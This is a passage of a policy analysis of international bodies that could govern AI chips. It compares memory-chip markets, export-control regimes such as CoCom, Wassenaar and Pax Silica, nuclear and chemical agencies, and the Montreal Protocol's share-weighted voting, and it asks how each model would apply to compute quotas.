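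Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 per cent from a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 per cent (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). The average price therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, though part of the increase may reflect the shift to more expensive types of DRAM.

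Prices were still rising late in the year, but more slowly. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* that TrendForce forecast an increase of 10 to 15 per cent for the fourth quarter and smaller ones during 2027. Industry sources told Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, that they expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less for the next two to three quarters. A new memory plant costs 15 to 20 billion dollars and usually takes several years to open. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, describes a risk that the industry will have too much capacity once new plants open, which would bring back the problem of 1985.

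In May, Jacob Helberg, a State Department undersecretary, called the memory-chip shortage a key priority for Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition (MacDailyNews' *Trump admin looks to ease memory chip crunch with supply chain bloc* (2026)). Its members include South Korea, the largest supplier of memory, and countries that mostly buy it, so it brings together sellers and buyers, as a commodity council would. But Helberg spoke of joint projects, such as an industrial hub in the Philippines, not quotas or a price range.

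Chip companies don't want governments to manage prices either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* that SEMI, an industry group, had sent the Trump administration a letter warning that steering prices or capacity would prolong the trouble. SEMI asked for tax breaks and the freedom to sign long-term supply contracts. The group has an obvious interest in high prices, but experience with the 1986 agreement gives its warning some support.

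### The comparison with an oil cartel

Chip-making states might be tempted to imitate OPEC because there are so few suppliers. A memory-chip cartel would need only South Korea and the United States, the home countries of the three large makers. They could limit exports to keep prices high, or threaten to cut off a country that displeased them. MITI's production cuts show that a government can organise such limits. Japanese law forbade chipmakers to agree on output among themselves, but they could all follow the same forecast from the ministry.

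Memory makers have also run a cartel without government help. They fixed DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, and American prosecutors later fined Samsung 300 million dollars and Hynix, now SK Hynix, 185 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron face a third DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. In June 2026 American consumers sued the three large makers for allegedly reviving the cartel (Vickers, 2026, in *US consumers allege Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron revived DRAM cartel*). Rising prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competitors often raise prices together in a shortage. Legal experts cited in TrendForce's *New DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron* (2026) say the plaintiffs will need proof of secret coordination. An article in Asia Times notes that this wave of prices "answers to no embargo and no statute", and the AI boom is enough to explain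 much of the increase.

A cartel of chip states would be harder to hold together than OPEC. The United States has the largest buyers of AI memory as well as Micron, so it would lose heavily from high prices. A country can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, but a chip factory becomes obsolete while it sits idle. High prices also attract competitors, as they attracted South Korean companies after 1986. American companies that can't get enough ordinary DRAM are already weighing whether to buy from China, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026).

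Taiwan would hardly need partners to restrict the supply of leading-edge processors, and new competitors would take much longer to appear. But TSMC depends on foreign machines, and Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so their customers could retaliate in ways that oil importers usually can't.

In defense of the commodity model, price management is arguably a real aim for ordinary memory. Makers fear the next glut and buyers are suffering from the present shortage, so makers could accept a price ceiling in return for a price floor, with both sides sharing control of the limits. Leading-edge AI chips offer much less room for such a bargain because they are not interchangeable, they improve quickly, and an agency that limited them for safety would deliberately keep supply below what buyers wanted.

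The two aims would conflict over HBM, which belongs partly to both markets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. A ceiling on memory prices would make AI data centres cheaper to build, and an agency for capability restraint would want the opposite.

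## CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement and Pax Silica: deciding on goods with military uses

The 1986 agreement dealt with chips as traded goods, but chips are also dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. By 1986 the United States and its allies had jointly restricted exports of such goods to their rivals for more than 35 years. They did this through CoCom, a committee in Paris that had no treaty and no weighted votes, and the restricted countries had no seat on it. Later bodies for dual-use technology changed many of CoCom's rules, but none gives a member more votes for a larger share of trade.

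### CoCom and its vetoes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950. By the end of the Cold War its members were the United States and sixteen allies, including Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. They tried to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China, and maintained lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list came to cover computers and chipmaking equipment.

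CoCom decided by unanimity, with one vote for each member, which made controls hard to introduce and hard to relax. When members considered adding a product to a list, one objection kept it off, and everyone could go on selling it. If the product was already on a list, a member that wanted to sell it to a Soviet customer had to ask for an exception, and one objection could stop the sale.

For much of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other CoCom member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it refused to approve exceptions for the Soviet Union, and its veto held the allies to that policy for most of the 1980s.

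Members carried out CoCom's decisions under their own laws, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. During the Korean War, it had adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China, and when talks on relaxing the rules failed in 1957, it announced that it would no longer apply the extra restrictions. Most other members followed. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. When the sale came to light, the US Congress punished the subsidiary by banning its products from the American market for three years.

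Washington could also exert pressure through a 1951 law, similar to the later MATCH Act, that threatened to end American aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The reasoning behind the commodity agreements would have given the United States a strong claim to extra votes in CoCom, since it was the leading producer of advanced technology and was paying for much of Europe's recovery. But extra votes would have added little to its existing influence and would have made the committee harder for the allies to defend at home.

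### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994 because its members no longer treated Russia as an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the Dutch town where governments agreed on it in 1995. It has 42 member states, including Russia, India and the former members of CoCom, but not China or Taiwan.

The members agree by consensus on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. If one member refuses a licence, another can still approve essentially the same sale and only has to tell the others within 60 days. EUV lithography machines, for example, are on the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch government still had to decide whether ASML could ship one to China, and the United States had to persuade it to refuse.

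Even this loose system depended on Russia's consent to new entries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments complained that it was blocking most proposals. Members still met and made small changes to the lists, but they did not adopt the controls Western governments most wanted, on new kinds of chip technology and quantum computers.

Spain, Britain, France, Canada and others then adopted those controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement by changing their national lists in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States issued matching controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design in the newest chips. American exporters no longer needed a licence to send most of these items to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the rules. A year later the European Commission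 added similar items to the EU's common list. The 2023 lithography arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan was also made outside Wassenaar.

Smaller groups can reach unanimity more easily. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is 73 per cent in a group of three, 17 per cent in a group of seventeen, as CoCom was, and about 1 per cent in a group of 42. Real governments bargain and often give way, so the true chances are higher, but agreement is still harder when more members can object.

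Weighted votes, as in the commodity agreements, would arguably have prevented the stalemate. Russia makes and buys few chips by world standards, so under any of the formulas for chip trade it would have had few votes and no veto. But under the same formula, other members could have outvoted Japan or the Netherlands on a control that cost them a great deal. Neither country has offered to accept that, and both preferred small groups in which they could still refuse.

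### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the latest attempt to organise friendly countries around chips and AI. Seven governments signed its declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF.

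Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined Pax Silica early in the year, followed by Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway. The largest group joined in June, including Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries, and Italy signed at the end of July. The EU is itself a signatory (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The Netherlands, which had attended the launch without signing, also signed in June. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said membership would strengthen the country's trading position (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Membership did not give the Dutch any formal way to stop the MATCH Act.

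Canada, Estonia and Taiwan are observers of Pax Silica. Estonia became an observer on 25 June and signed a separate declaration on AI, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Thirty-five countries have signed such a statement on expanding access to AI, so a country can join part of the programme without signing the main text.

### How Pax Silica takes decisions

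The main text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and has no voting rule or other procedure for taking decisions. It creates no council or secretariat and imposes no binding duties. Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". It comes closest to export controls in a passage on cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. The declaration also calls for coordination against overcapacity and dumping, the same worries that led to the 1986 agreement, but it sets no prices or market shares.

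Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, was no more specific at the launch. When journalists asked what signatories would have to do, he gave few details beyond sharing information, and he avoided saying directly whether members would have to curtail exports to China. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the declaration as non-binding and notes that it neither creates nor removes any agreement between states.

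A smaller group of ten countries went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration defines two kinds of asset the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile country a significant military advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

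The declaration also proposes five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in major industries, cooperation on supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of the technology itself. CoCom too began by agreeing on what was sensitive, but its lists had consequences for particular sales. The new declaration does not by itself ban any trade or create treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains. Governments would have to take any such measures later. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration leaves its implementation open, and the published accounts of the working groups mention no voting procedure.

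In practice, Pax Silica makes decisions by invitation and signature. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which all members sign one declaration and the United States then makes separate agreements with each partner. A government that dislikes a project can stay out without stopping the others. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU signed the first declaration but not the San Francisco one. The ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration do not include Taiwan, the main source of leading-edge chips, or the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

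Pax Silica's funding also comes through separate decisions. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put 250 million dollars of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that could cost up to 50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund Congress had actually provided. At least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Members of the commodity councils paid in proportion to their votes, but Pax Silica's members owe no fixed contribution, so they cannot claim influence in return for one.

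This flexibility has helped the group grow quickly. Bean considers it the best-placed initiative of its kind, while acknowledging complaints that it is unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it had produced few tangible results by the time of writing. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) criticises the signatories as "an exclusive small circle". The group is looser than CoCom, though, since Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to its Chinese-backed counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

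The table compares the power of a single member in the three bodies.

| Body | Can one member block a new common control? | Can one member block another's sale? |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes | Yes, if the product is on a list and the buyer is in a restricted country |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | No |
| Pax Silica | It has no procedure for adopting one | No |

In December 2025, the month Pax Silica began, the United States authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. If CoCom's rules had applied, Japan or any other member could have vetoed those sales. Pax Silica gave the other signatories no say in the matter. Elcano judges that the United States allowed the sales partly as a concession to Nvidia.

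### Why security bodies avoid weighted votes

The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton compared the voting rules of more than 200 intergovernmental organisations and found that security bodies tend towards unanimity. NATO, for example, decides by consensus. The United Nations Security Council is a partial exception. Nine of its fifteen members can pass a resolution, but each of the five permanent members has a veto. The strongest military powers accepted majority voting there only on condition that the majority could not overrule them.

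One reason is that a government has more to lose from a vote on military goods than from one on coffee. A coffee exporter that lost a vote on quotas sold less coffee that year, but it could hope to win the next vote or ask the council for relief. If a government were outvoted on selling advanced chips to a rival, it might later face weapons that used them. The council could offer nothing to make up for that, and a larger share of votes would do little to reassure a government that could still be outvoted.

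Embargoes also need more complete support than quotas do. In a hypothetical market, ten suppliers each produce a tenth of world output, and a rival country buys a tenth of it. If nine suppliers each cut their total sales by 10 per cent and the last changes nothing, world supply still falls by 9 per cent, nine-tenths of the intended cut. If the nine instead stop selling to the rival, the last supplier can redirect its output and meet all the rival's needs, so the embargo may achieve nothing. The nine must therefore win over the last supplier, since outvoting it does not help.

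An embargo on leading-edge chips and the machines that make them is easier to organise than CoCom's because far fewer suppliers need to agree. The small number of suppliers also weakens the case for a voting formula, because two or three governments can settle the matter by negotiation.

Commodity agreements gave buyers half the votes because both buyers and sellers had a legitimate interest in the price. Export controls exist to deny certain buyers the goods, so suppliers leave those buyers out. If a chip council classed its members by net trade, China would dominate the importing group, and a distributed-majority rule would let it veto any control on itself.

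Suppliers' decisions can also go against buyers they regard as friends. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The Atlantic Council notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the middle tier, objected to rules that would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration later withdrew the framework, and all three countries are now among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. They improved their position by bargaining with Washington, which could change its mind again. A council in which buyers held half the votes would have given these countries a more reliable voice, and this is probably the best argument for the commodity model over the way governments now control chips.

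### Two exceptions in trade law

International trade law treats commodity pacts and security controls differently. Article XI of GATT bans most restrictions on exports, and Japan broke this ban in the 1980s. A coffee quota or an embargo on chips would also break it unless an exception applied.

Commodity agreements have their own exception, Article XX(h). It protects measures a government takes under an intergovernmental commodity agreement if the agreement, or the criteria it follows, has been submitted to GATT's members and they have not disapproved. A note to the article extends this protection to agreements that follow principles the United Nations' Economic and Social Council approved in March 1947. Those principles came from an early draft of the Havana Charter. The Charter never took effect because the United States did not ratify it, but its principle of an equal voice for importing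 countries survived through the note. Measures under Article XX must also not discriminate unfairly between countries or be a disguised restriction on trade.

Governments justify export controls under Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or is taken during a war or another international emergency. The article does not require the government to consult its customers or give them votes, and Article XX's rule against unfair discrimination does not apply to it. The Havana Charter similarly exempted agreements that governments made on behalf of a military establishment to meet essential security needs, so its rule of equal votes would not have covered them.

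GATT's members considered the security exception as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing it export licences for goods that other countries were allowed to buy. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The American licensing system began the embargo that CoCom started to coordinate a few months later.

More recent WTO panels have been less willing to defer entirely to the government concerned. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether an international emergency existed, although the state had wide freedom to decide what was necessary. On 9 December 2022, other panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency. The United States rejected those rulings and insisted that only it could judge its own security.

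Three days later, China filed a WTO complaint about the American chip controls. It argued that they broke the ban on export restrictions and the duty to treat members equally. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. Two years later the case was still in consultations, the stage before a panel. A ruling for China might have had little effect, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and the losing side can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

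The law therefore gives chip suppliers no reason to grant buyers half the votes. A treaty to steady the price of memory chips would need Article XX(h) or special permission from the WTO's members, and either would create pressure for equal votes. A group of suppliers that restricted AI chips for security reasons would rely on Article XXI and could leave the buyers out. The legal choice would be harder for a treaty meant to make AI safer in general, because the security exception fits a military threat better than a risk of accidents. Countries that joined would be unlikely to sue one another over limits they had accepted, but countries outside the treaty could still sue those that joined.

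### Nuclear and chemical agencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the strongest evidence against this argument. Uranium and reactor technology are clearly dual-use goods, and the agency's members include both suppliers and buyers, yet it decides by majority.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors has 35 members with one vote each. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, while a few, such as the size of the budget, need two-thirds. The board reserves some seats, usually 13, for countries it considers the most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. The agency's general conference elects the rest. A country's position in the nuclear industry can therefore earn it a seat, but not extra votes.

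These votes can pass over the objections of major powers, so security bodies can evidently decide serious matters without unanimity. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the commitments that let inspectors check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nineteen members voted in favour, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

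But the board was judging whether Iran had kept its promises, and it cannot impose sanctions itself. It can refer a country to the Security Council, but Russia and China can each veto sanctions there, so being outvoted on the board had little consequence for them.

Decisions on what to sell follow yet another procedure. The main exporters of nuclear technology set common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The group works by consensus, and each government issues its own licences. In 2008 the United States had to win over several reluctant members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, to get an exemption allowing sales of civilian nuclear technology to India.

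Chemicals have a similar division of labour. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the ban on these weapons, has an executive council of 41 states. Each has one vote, and substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority. Its treaty makes more use of industrial data than the IAEA's does. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, as measured by published statistics. Exporting countries coordinate their controls on chemicals by consensus in a separate body, the Australia Group.

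A defender of the commodity model can cite these agencies as evidence that buyers and suppliers can govern a dual-use technology together, and that production figures can help decide who sits on the governing board. The defender can also point out that CoCom was an embargo against outsiders, whereas an AI agency would restrain its own members. The main reason for excluding buyers would therefore disappear.

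That last argument is sound about membership, but it makes majority voting harder to accept. The IAEA's board has never voted on how many nuclear weapons the United States or China may have. Those two countries agreed to inspections of others and only limited inspections of themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own arsenals directly, and each was free to refuse. An AI agency that could limit compute would be voting on the capabilities of its strongest members. The United States and China would probably both demand a veto over the limit, even if they let a majority decide whether a member had broken it.

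## The Montreal Protocol: share-weighted votes used to restrain production

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For its first few years, some decisions depended partly on how much of those chemicals the supporting countries used. It is therefore a good test of the view that share-based votes suit treaties that manage a price but not those that restrain production.

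### What the treaty limited

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents, are too stable to break down near the ground. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Halons, used in some fire extinguishers, release bromine, which has a similar effect. Common CFCs and halons last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere, according to Gallagher's *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992).

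The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), covered five CFCs and three halons. It froze each member's production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989. Both had to fall to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Producers could exceed their limits slightly, mainly to supply developing countries, and developing countries that used very little of the controlled substances had ten extra years to comply. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which made it unnecessary to class members as exporters or importers.

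Few countries made these chemicals. Twelve countries and the European Economic Community (EEC) accounted for 99.5 per cent of the production that members reported for 1986, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in its *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991). A handful of chemical companies dominated the business, though none had a share as large as TSMC's in leading-edge chips. DuPont of the United States made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and its rivals included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany.

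### The 1987 voting rules

Each country had one vote. To tighten the limits, members first had to seek consensus. If that failed, two-thirds of the members present and voting could decide, as long as those in favour represented at least 50 per cent of the members' total consumption. The decision then bound all members, including those that had voted against it.

Under a stricter rule, the scheduled 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members present and voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Consumption shares also determined when the treaty could start, since it needed eleven ratifications from countries or organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption.

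UNEP put the United States at 28.19 per cent of world consumption in 1986, the EEC at 27.12, Japan at 11.30 and the Soviet Union at 10.83. The Soviet figure is doubtful, because Moscow labelled its data as 1990 data. The voting rules counted only the members' consumption, which in May 1991 was 93 per cent of the world total, so each member's share for voting was slightly higher than its share of world consumption. The table shows which groups could have blocked a decision if every member had voted.

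| Opponents | Share of members' consumption | Could they block tighter limits? | Could they stop others from cancelling the 50% cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.3% | No | No |
| EEC | 29.2% | No | No |
| United States and Japan | 42.5% | No | Yes |
| United States and EEC | 59.5% | Yes | Yes |
| EEC, Japan and Soviet Union | 53.0% | Yes | Yes |
| All developing members | 6.1% | Yes, by number of votes | Yes, by number of votes |

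Countries with more than half of consumption could block tighter limits on share alone, while those with only a little over a third could block cancellation of the 50 per cent cut. The cut would take effect without a further vote, whereas coffee quotas needed a new decision every year, which two large importers could block. Under the Montreal rules, a large user that wanted to escape the cut had to assemble a very large majority or leave the treaty.

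Weighting by consumption also gave Europe less influence than weighting by production would have. British industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament, put 1986 production of the four main CFCs at 440,000 tonnes in the European Community, 300,000 in the United States and 290,000 elsewhere. The Community's 43 per cent share would have been enough to block a cancellation by itself if votes had been weighted by production. Its share of consumption was much lower because it exported so much.

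The Montreal thresholds would work less well for AI compute. If every country with large AI systems joined, the United States would hold about three-quarters of those systems' computing power and could block tighter limits alone, which no country could do for CFCs. China's share would be too small to block either kind of decision.

### Why the members dropped the consumption test

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to replace the consumption test. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) still requires two-thirds of the members voting, but these must include a majority of the developing members and a majority of the others. This is a distributed majority, as in the coffee agreement, except that the groups are divided by wealth and each country has one vote. The rule is still in the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987),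 which includes changes up to 2018.

The new voting rule reduced the largest users' influence. UNEP's 1991 report lists 70 member states, 38 of them developing. The United States and the twelve EEC states could have blocked tighter limits under the old rule, but under the new one they had only 13 of the 32 votes in the richer group, too few to block a decision. Developing members needed 24 votes to block a decision under the old rule, just over a third of the total. Under the new rule they needed only 19, because a tie within their group was enough.

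Gallagher attributes the change to a new concern for developing countries that used little of the chemicals. The members needed these countries to join. Finland's environment minister, who opened the London meeting, said that making money and technology available to them was a major task, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The same meeting created a three-year, $160 million fund to help them comply. The fund could grow to $240 million if countries such as China and India joined, and China joined in June 1991. A consumption test gave developing countries little weight because it measured what they already used, but part of the danger to the ozone layer came from refrigerators and factories they had yet to build.

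The members have agreed on limits without voting under either formula. In *Framework for the Future*, a study of voting in climate negotiations, Kemp (2014) reports that they had passed all their decisions by consensus. These include the London decision to end CFC production by 2000, which they made while the consumption test was still in force. They later moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries.

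Kemp argues that the possibility of a vote helps produce consensus, because a country that expects to lose has reason to bargain. He contrasts this with the United Nations climate convention, whose members never agreed on voting rules, so one government can hold up the rest. The argument is plausible, but the ozone negotiators also had cheaper substitutes available and a much smaller industry to regulate, so their success can't show how much the voting rule contributed.

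Members' willingness to be outvoted is still striking. In 1982 President Reagan objected to a clause in the Law of the Sea Convention that allowed changes without every member's approval. Gallagher notes that negotiators seem to have given little attention to the similar clause in the Montreal Protocol. But the Protocol's clause covered only chemicals that members had already agreed to control. To add new ones, they had to amend the treaty, and an amendment bound only the countries that ratified it.

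### Why large producers tend to oppose limits

Suppose a limit has a total cost of *C*, which members bear in proportion to their shares of production or use. Each member also gains *b* from the reduced danger. A member with share *s* benefits overall only if *b* exceeds *sC*, that is, if *s* is below *b*/*C*. If votes follow shares, the members most likely to lose from the limit have the most votes.

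For example, country A makes 55 per cent of a dangerous product and nine other countries make 5 per cent each. A proposed limit is worth 10 to each of the ten countries. The table compares a limit that imposes a small burden with one that imposes a large burden.

| Total cost of the limit | Net result for A | Net result for each other country | Combined result | Votes by share | One vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
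| 60 | −23 | +7 | +40 | Fails, 45% to 55% | Passes, 9 to 1 |
| 150 | −72.5 | +2.5 | −50 | Fails, 45% to 55% | Passes, 9 to 1 |

Voting by share defeats the cheap limit, which would leave the ten countries better off as a group, while giving each country one vote passes the expensive limit, which costs more than it is worth. An agency set up to restrain a product has more reason to worry about rejecting a worthwhile limit than about passing a wasteful one. The other nine countries could also pay A to accept the cheap limit. If they paid it 23, A would break even and they would still be 40 better off.

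Coffee quotas did not have this problem among exporters. Quotas raised the price, which benefited the largest exporters most, so the countries with the most votes usually had good reason to support them.

Votes based on current use would also penalise a country for cutting early. American consumption of CFCs fell by a quarter between 1986 and 1989, while Japan's rose by a quarter, according to UNEP's figures. Japan's then fell to 16 per cent below its 1986 level in the first year of the freeze, so buyers had probably been stocking up. If votes had depended on 1989 consumption, Japan would have gained influence by consuming more just before the limit began. A fixed base year avoids this, but for chips the base year would soon be out of date.

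### When producers welcome a limit

The United States was the largest single user of CFCs, yet by 1987 it was pressing for strong controls. One reason is that American officials valued the treaty's benefit to their own country, in skin cancers prevented, at far more than the cost of replacing the chemicals. In the formula, *b* was high enough to outweigh even a 30 per cent share of the cost.

A production limit can also benefit producers. If it cuts a company's sales volume by 20 per cent and raises the price by 30 per cent, revenue rises by 4 per cent. Many users of CFCs had no immediate alternative, so producers could expect to charge more. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover this windfall.

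The largest producers could then sell the substitutes, which few customers would have bought while CFCs were cheap. DuPont had opposed regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986. Gallagher criticises governments for placing no binding controls in 1990 on HCFCs, substitutes that still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. In her view, this left the industry to decide how much to rely on them. Members also had to stop importing controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so producers that accepted the limits had some protection from competitors that did not.

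Chipmakers could benefit from a mild limit for the first of these reasons. TSMC's customers have few alternatives, and the production cuts Japan organised in 1987 helped raise memory chip prices. But demand for AI chips is growing much faster than demand for CFCs was. If sales would otherwise have doubled, a company held to its present output would have to double its prices to earn the same revenue. It would also have paid for new factories it could not fully use, unless it switched them to other kinds of chip. Taiwan might therefore support a small reduction in growth but oppose a freeze.

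Cloud companies would probably lobby the agency to restrict new chips rather than how much compute anyone may use to train a model. If it restricts new chips, the companies that already own large data centres can charge more for computing time, and new competitors will struggle to enter the market. If it restricts training compute, the largest owners lose the use they most want to make of their chips.

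The leading states would make a similar calculation. A freeze would preserve the American lead over China in compute, which is five to one by Epoch AI's figures, whereas an equal cap for every country would remove it. The United States might therefore vote for a freeze that China would reject. It might also reject both the freeze and the cap if it expected to gain more from continued competition. A council that allocated votes by compute would most easily pass limits that left the leader ahead.

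The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. A new refrigerant cooled food while doing less damage to the ozone layer, so the producers' interest in selling it helped the treaty. The nearest substitute for more AI chips is better software, which gets more out of each chip. A company with unusually efficient software might welcome a chip limit that held back its rivals, but its own systems would keep getting more capable.

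### Why a fixed number of chips does not fix capability

A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage to the ozone layer whichever year a factory makes it. The protocol could therefore add up quantities of different chemicals by giving each a fixed weight, called its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10, so a tonne of that halon counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Scientists could refine these estimates, but the molecules did not change.

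How much AI developers can do with a chip changes quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

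Other estimates are lower but still large. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Falling prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between companies, so they overstate how much more developers can get from a fixed set of chips.

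A hypothetical treaty allows 1 million AI chips worldwide and lets owners replace them only with chips of the same speed. At the start, one copy of an AI system needs ten chips, so the world can run 100,000 copies. The middle column below assumes that better software cuts the number of chips needed for the same performance to a third each year. The last column uses the full 13-fold fall in cost as an upper bound.

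| Years after the quota begins | Copies if efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Copies if efficiency rises 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 900,000 | 16.9 million |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 219.7 million |

Even if all members obey the quota, the chips can do 27 times as much work after three years on the lower assumption of a threefold annual gain. To keep the number of copies constant, the agency would have to cut the quota by two-thirds every year, leaving about 37,000 of the original million chips after three years. With a 13-fold annual gain, it would have to cut the quota by 92 per cent a year. By comparison, the 1987 protocol planned to halve CFCs over about nine years.

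More copies of a system do not make it more intelligent. But developers also find better ways to train models, and they could use the same million chips to train stronger ones. A quota that counted chips without fixing their speed would be weaker still, because owners could replace old chips with faster ones.

A chip quota could still slow progress considerably. If the number of chips would otherwise double each year while efficiency tripled, total capacity would grow 216-fold in three years. With a quota that kept the number of chips constant, it would grow 27-fold, an eighth as much. The quota might also slow software improvements, since researchers need chips for experiments.

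CFCs pose a similar difficulty because they accumulate. Gallagher reports that, even with the 1987 cuts, scientists expected chlorine in the lower atmosphere to rise from 3.6 parts per billion in about 1990 to 6.1 by the middle of the 21st century. Under the stricter 1990 schedule, the expected peak was 4.0. The members needed to tighten the original limits, and they had a procedure for doing so without ratifying a new treaty each time.

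A defender of share-based voting could borrow that procedure for AI. The Montreal rules let members revise both the weight of each chemical and the limits by the same majority. A chip agency could likewise weight each type of chip by its speed and raise all the weights every year to account for better software. If the members agreed in advance on how to calculate the increase, no large producer could stop it by withholding its vote.

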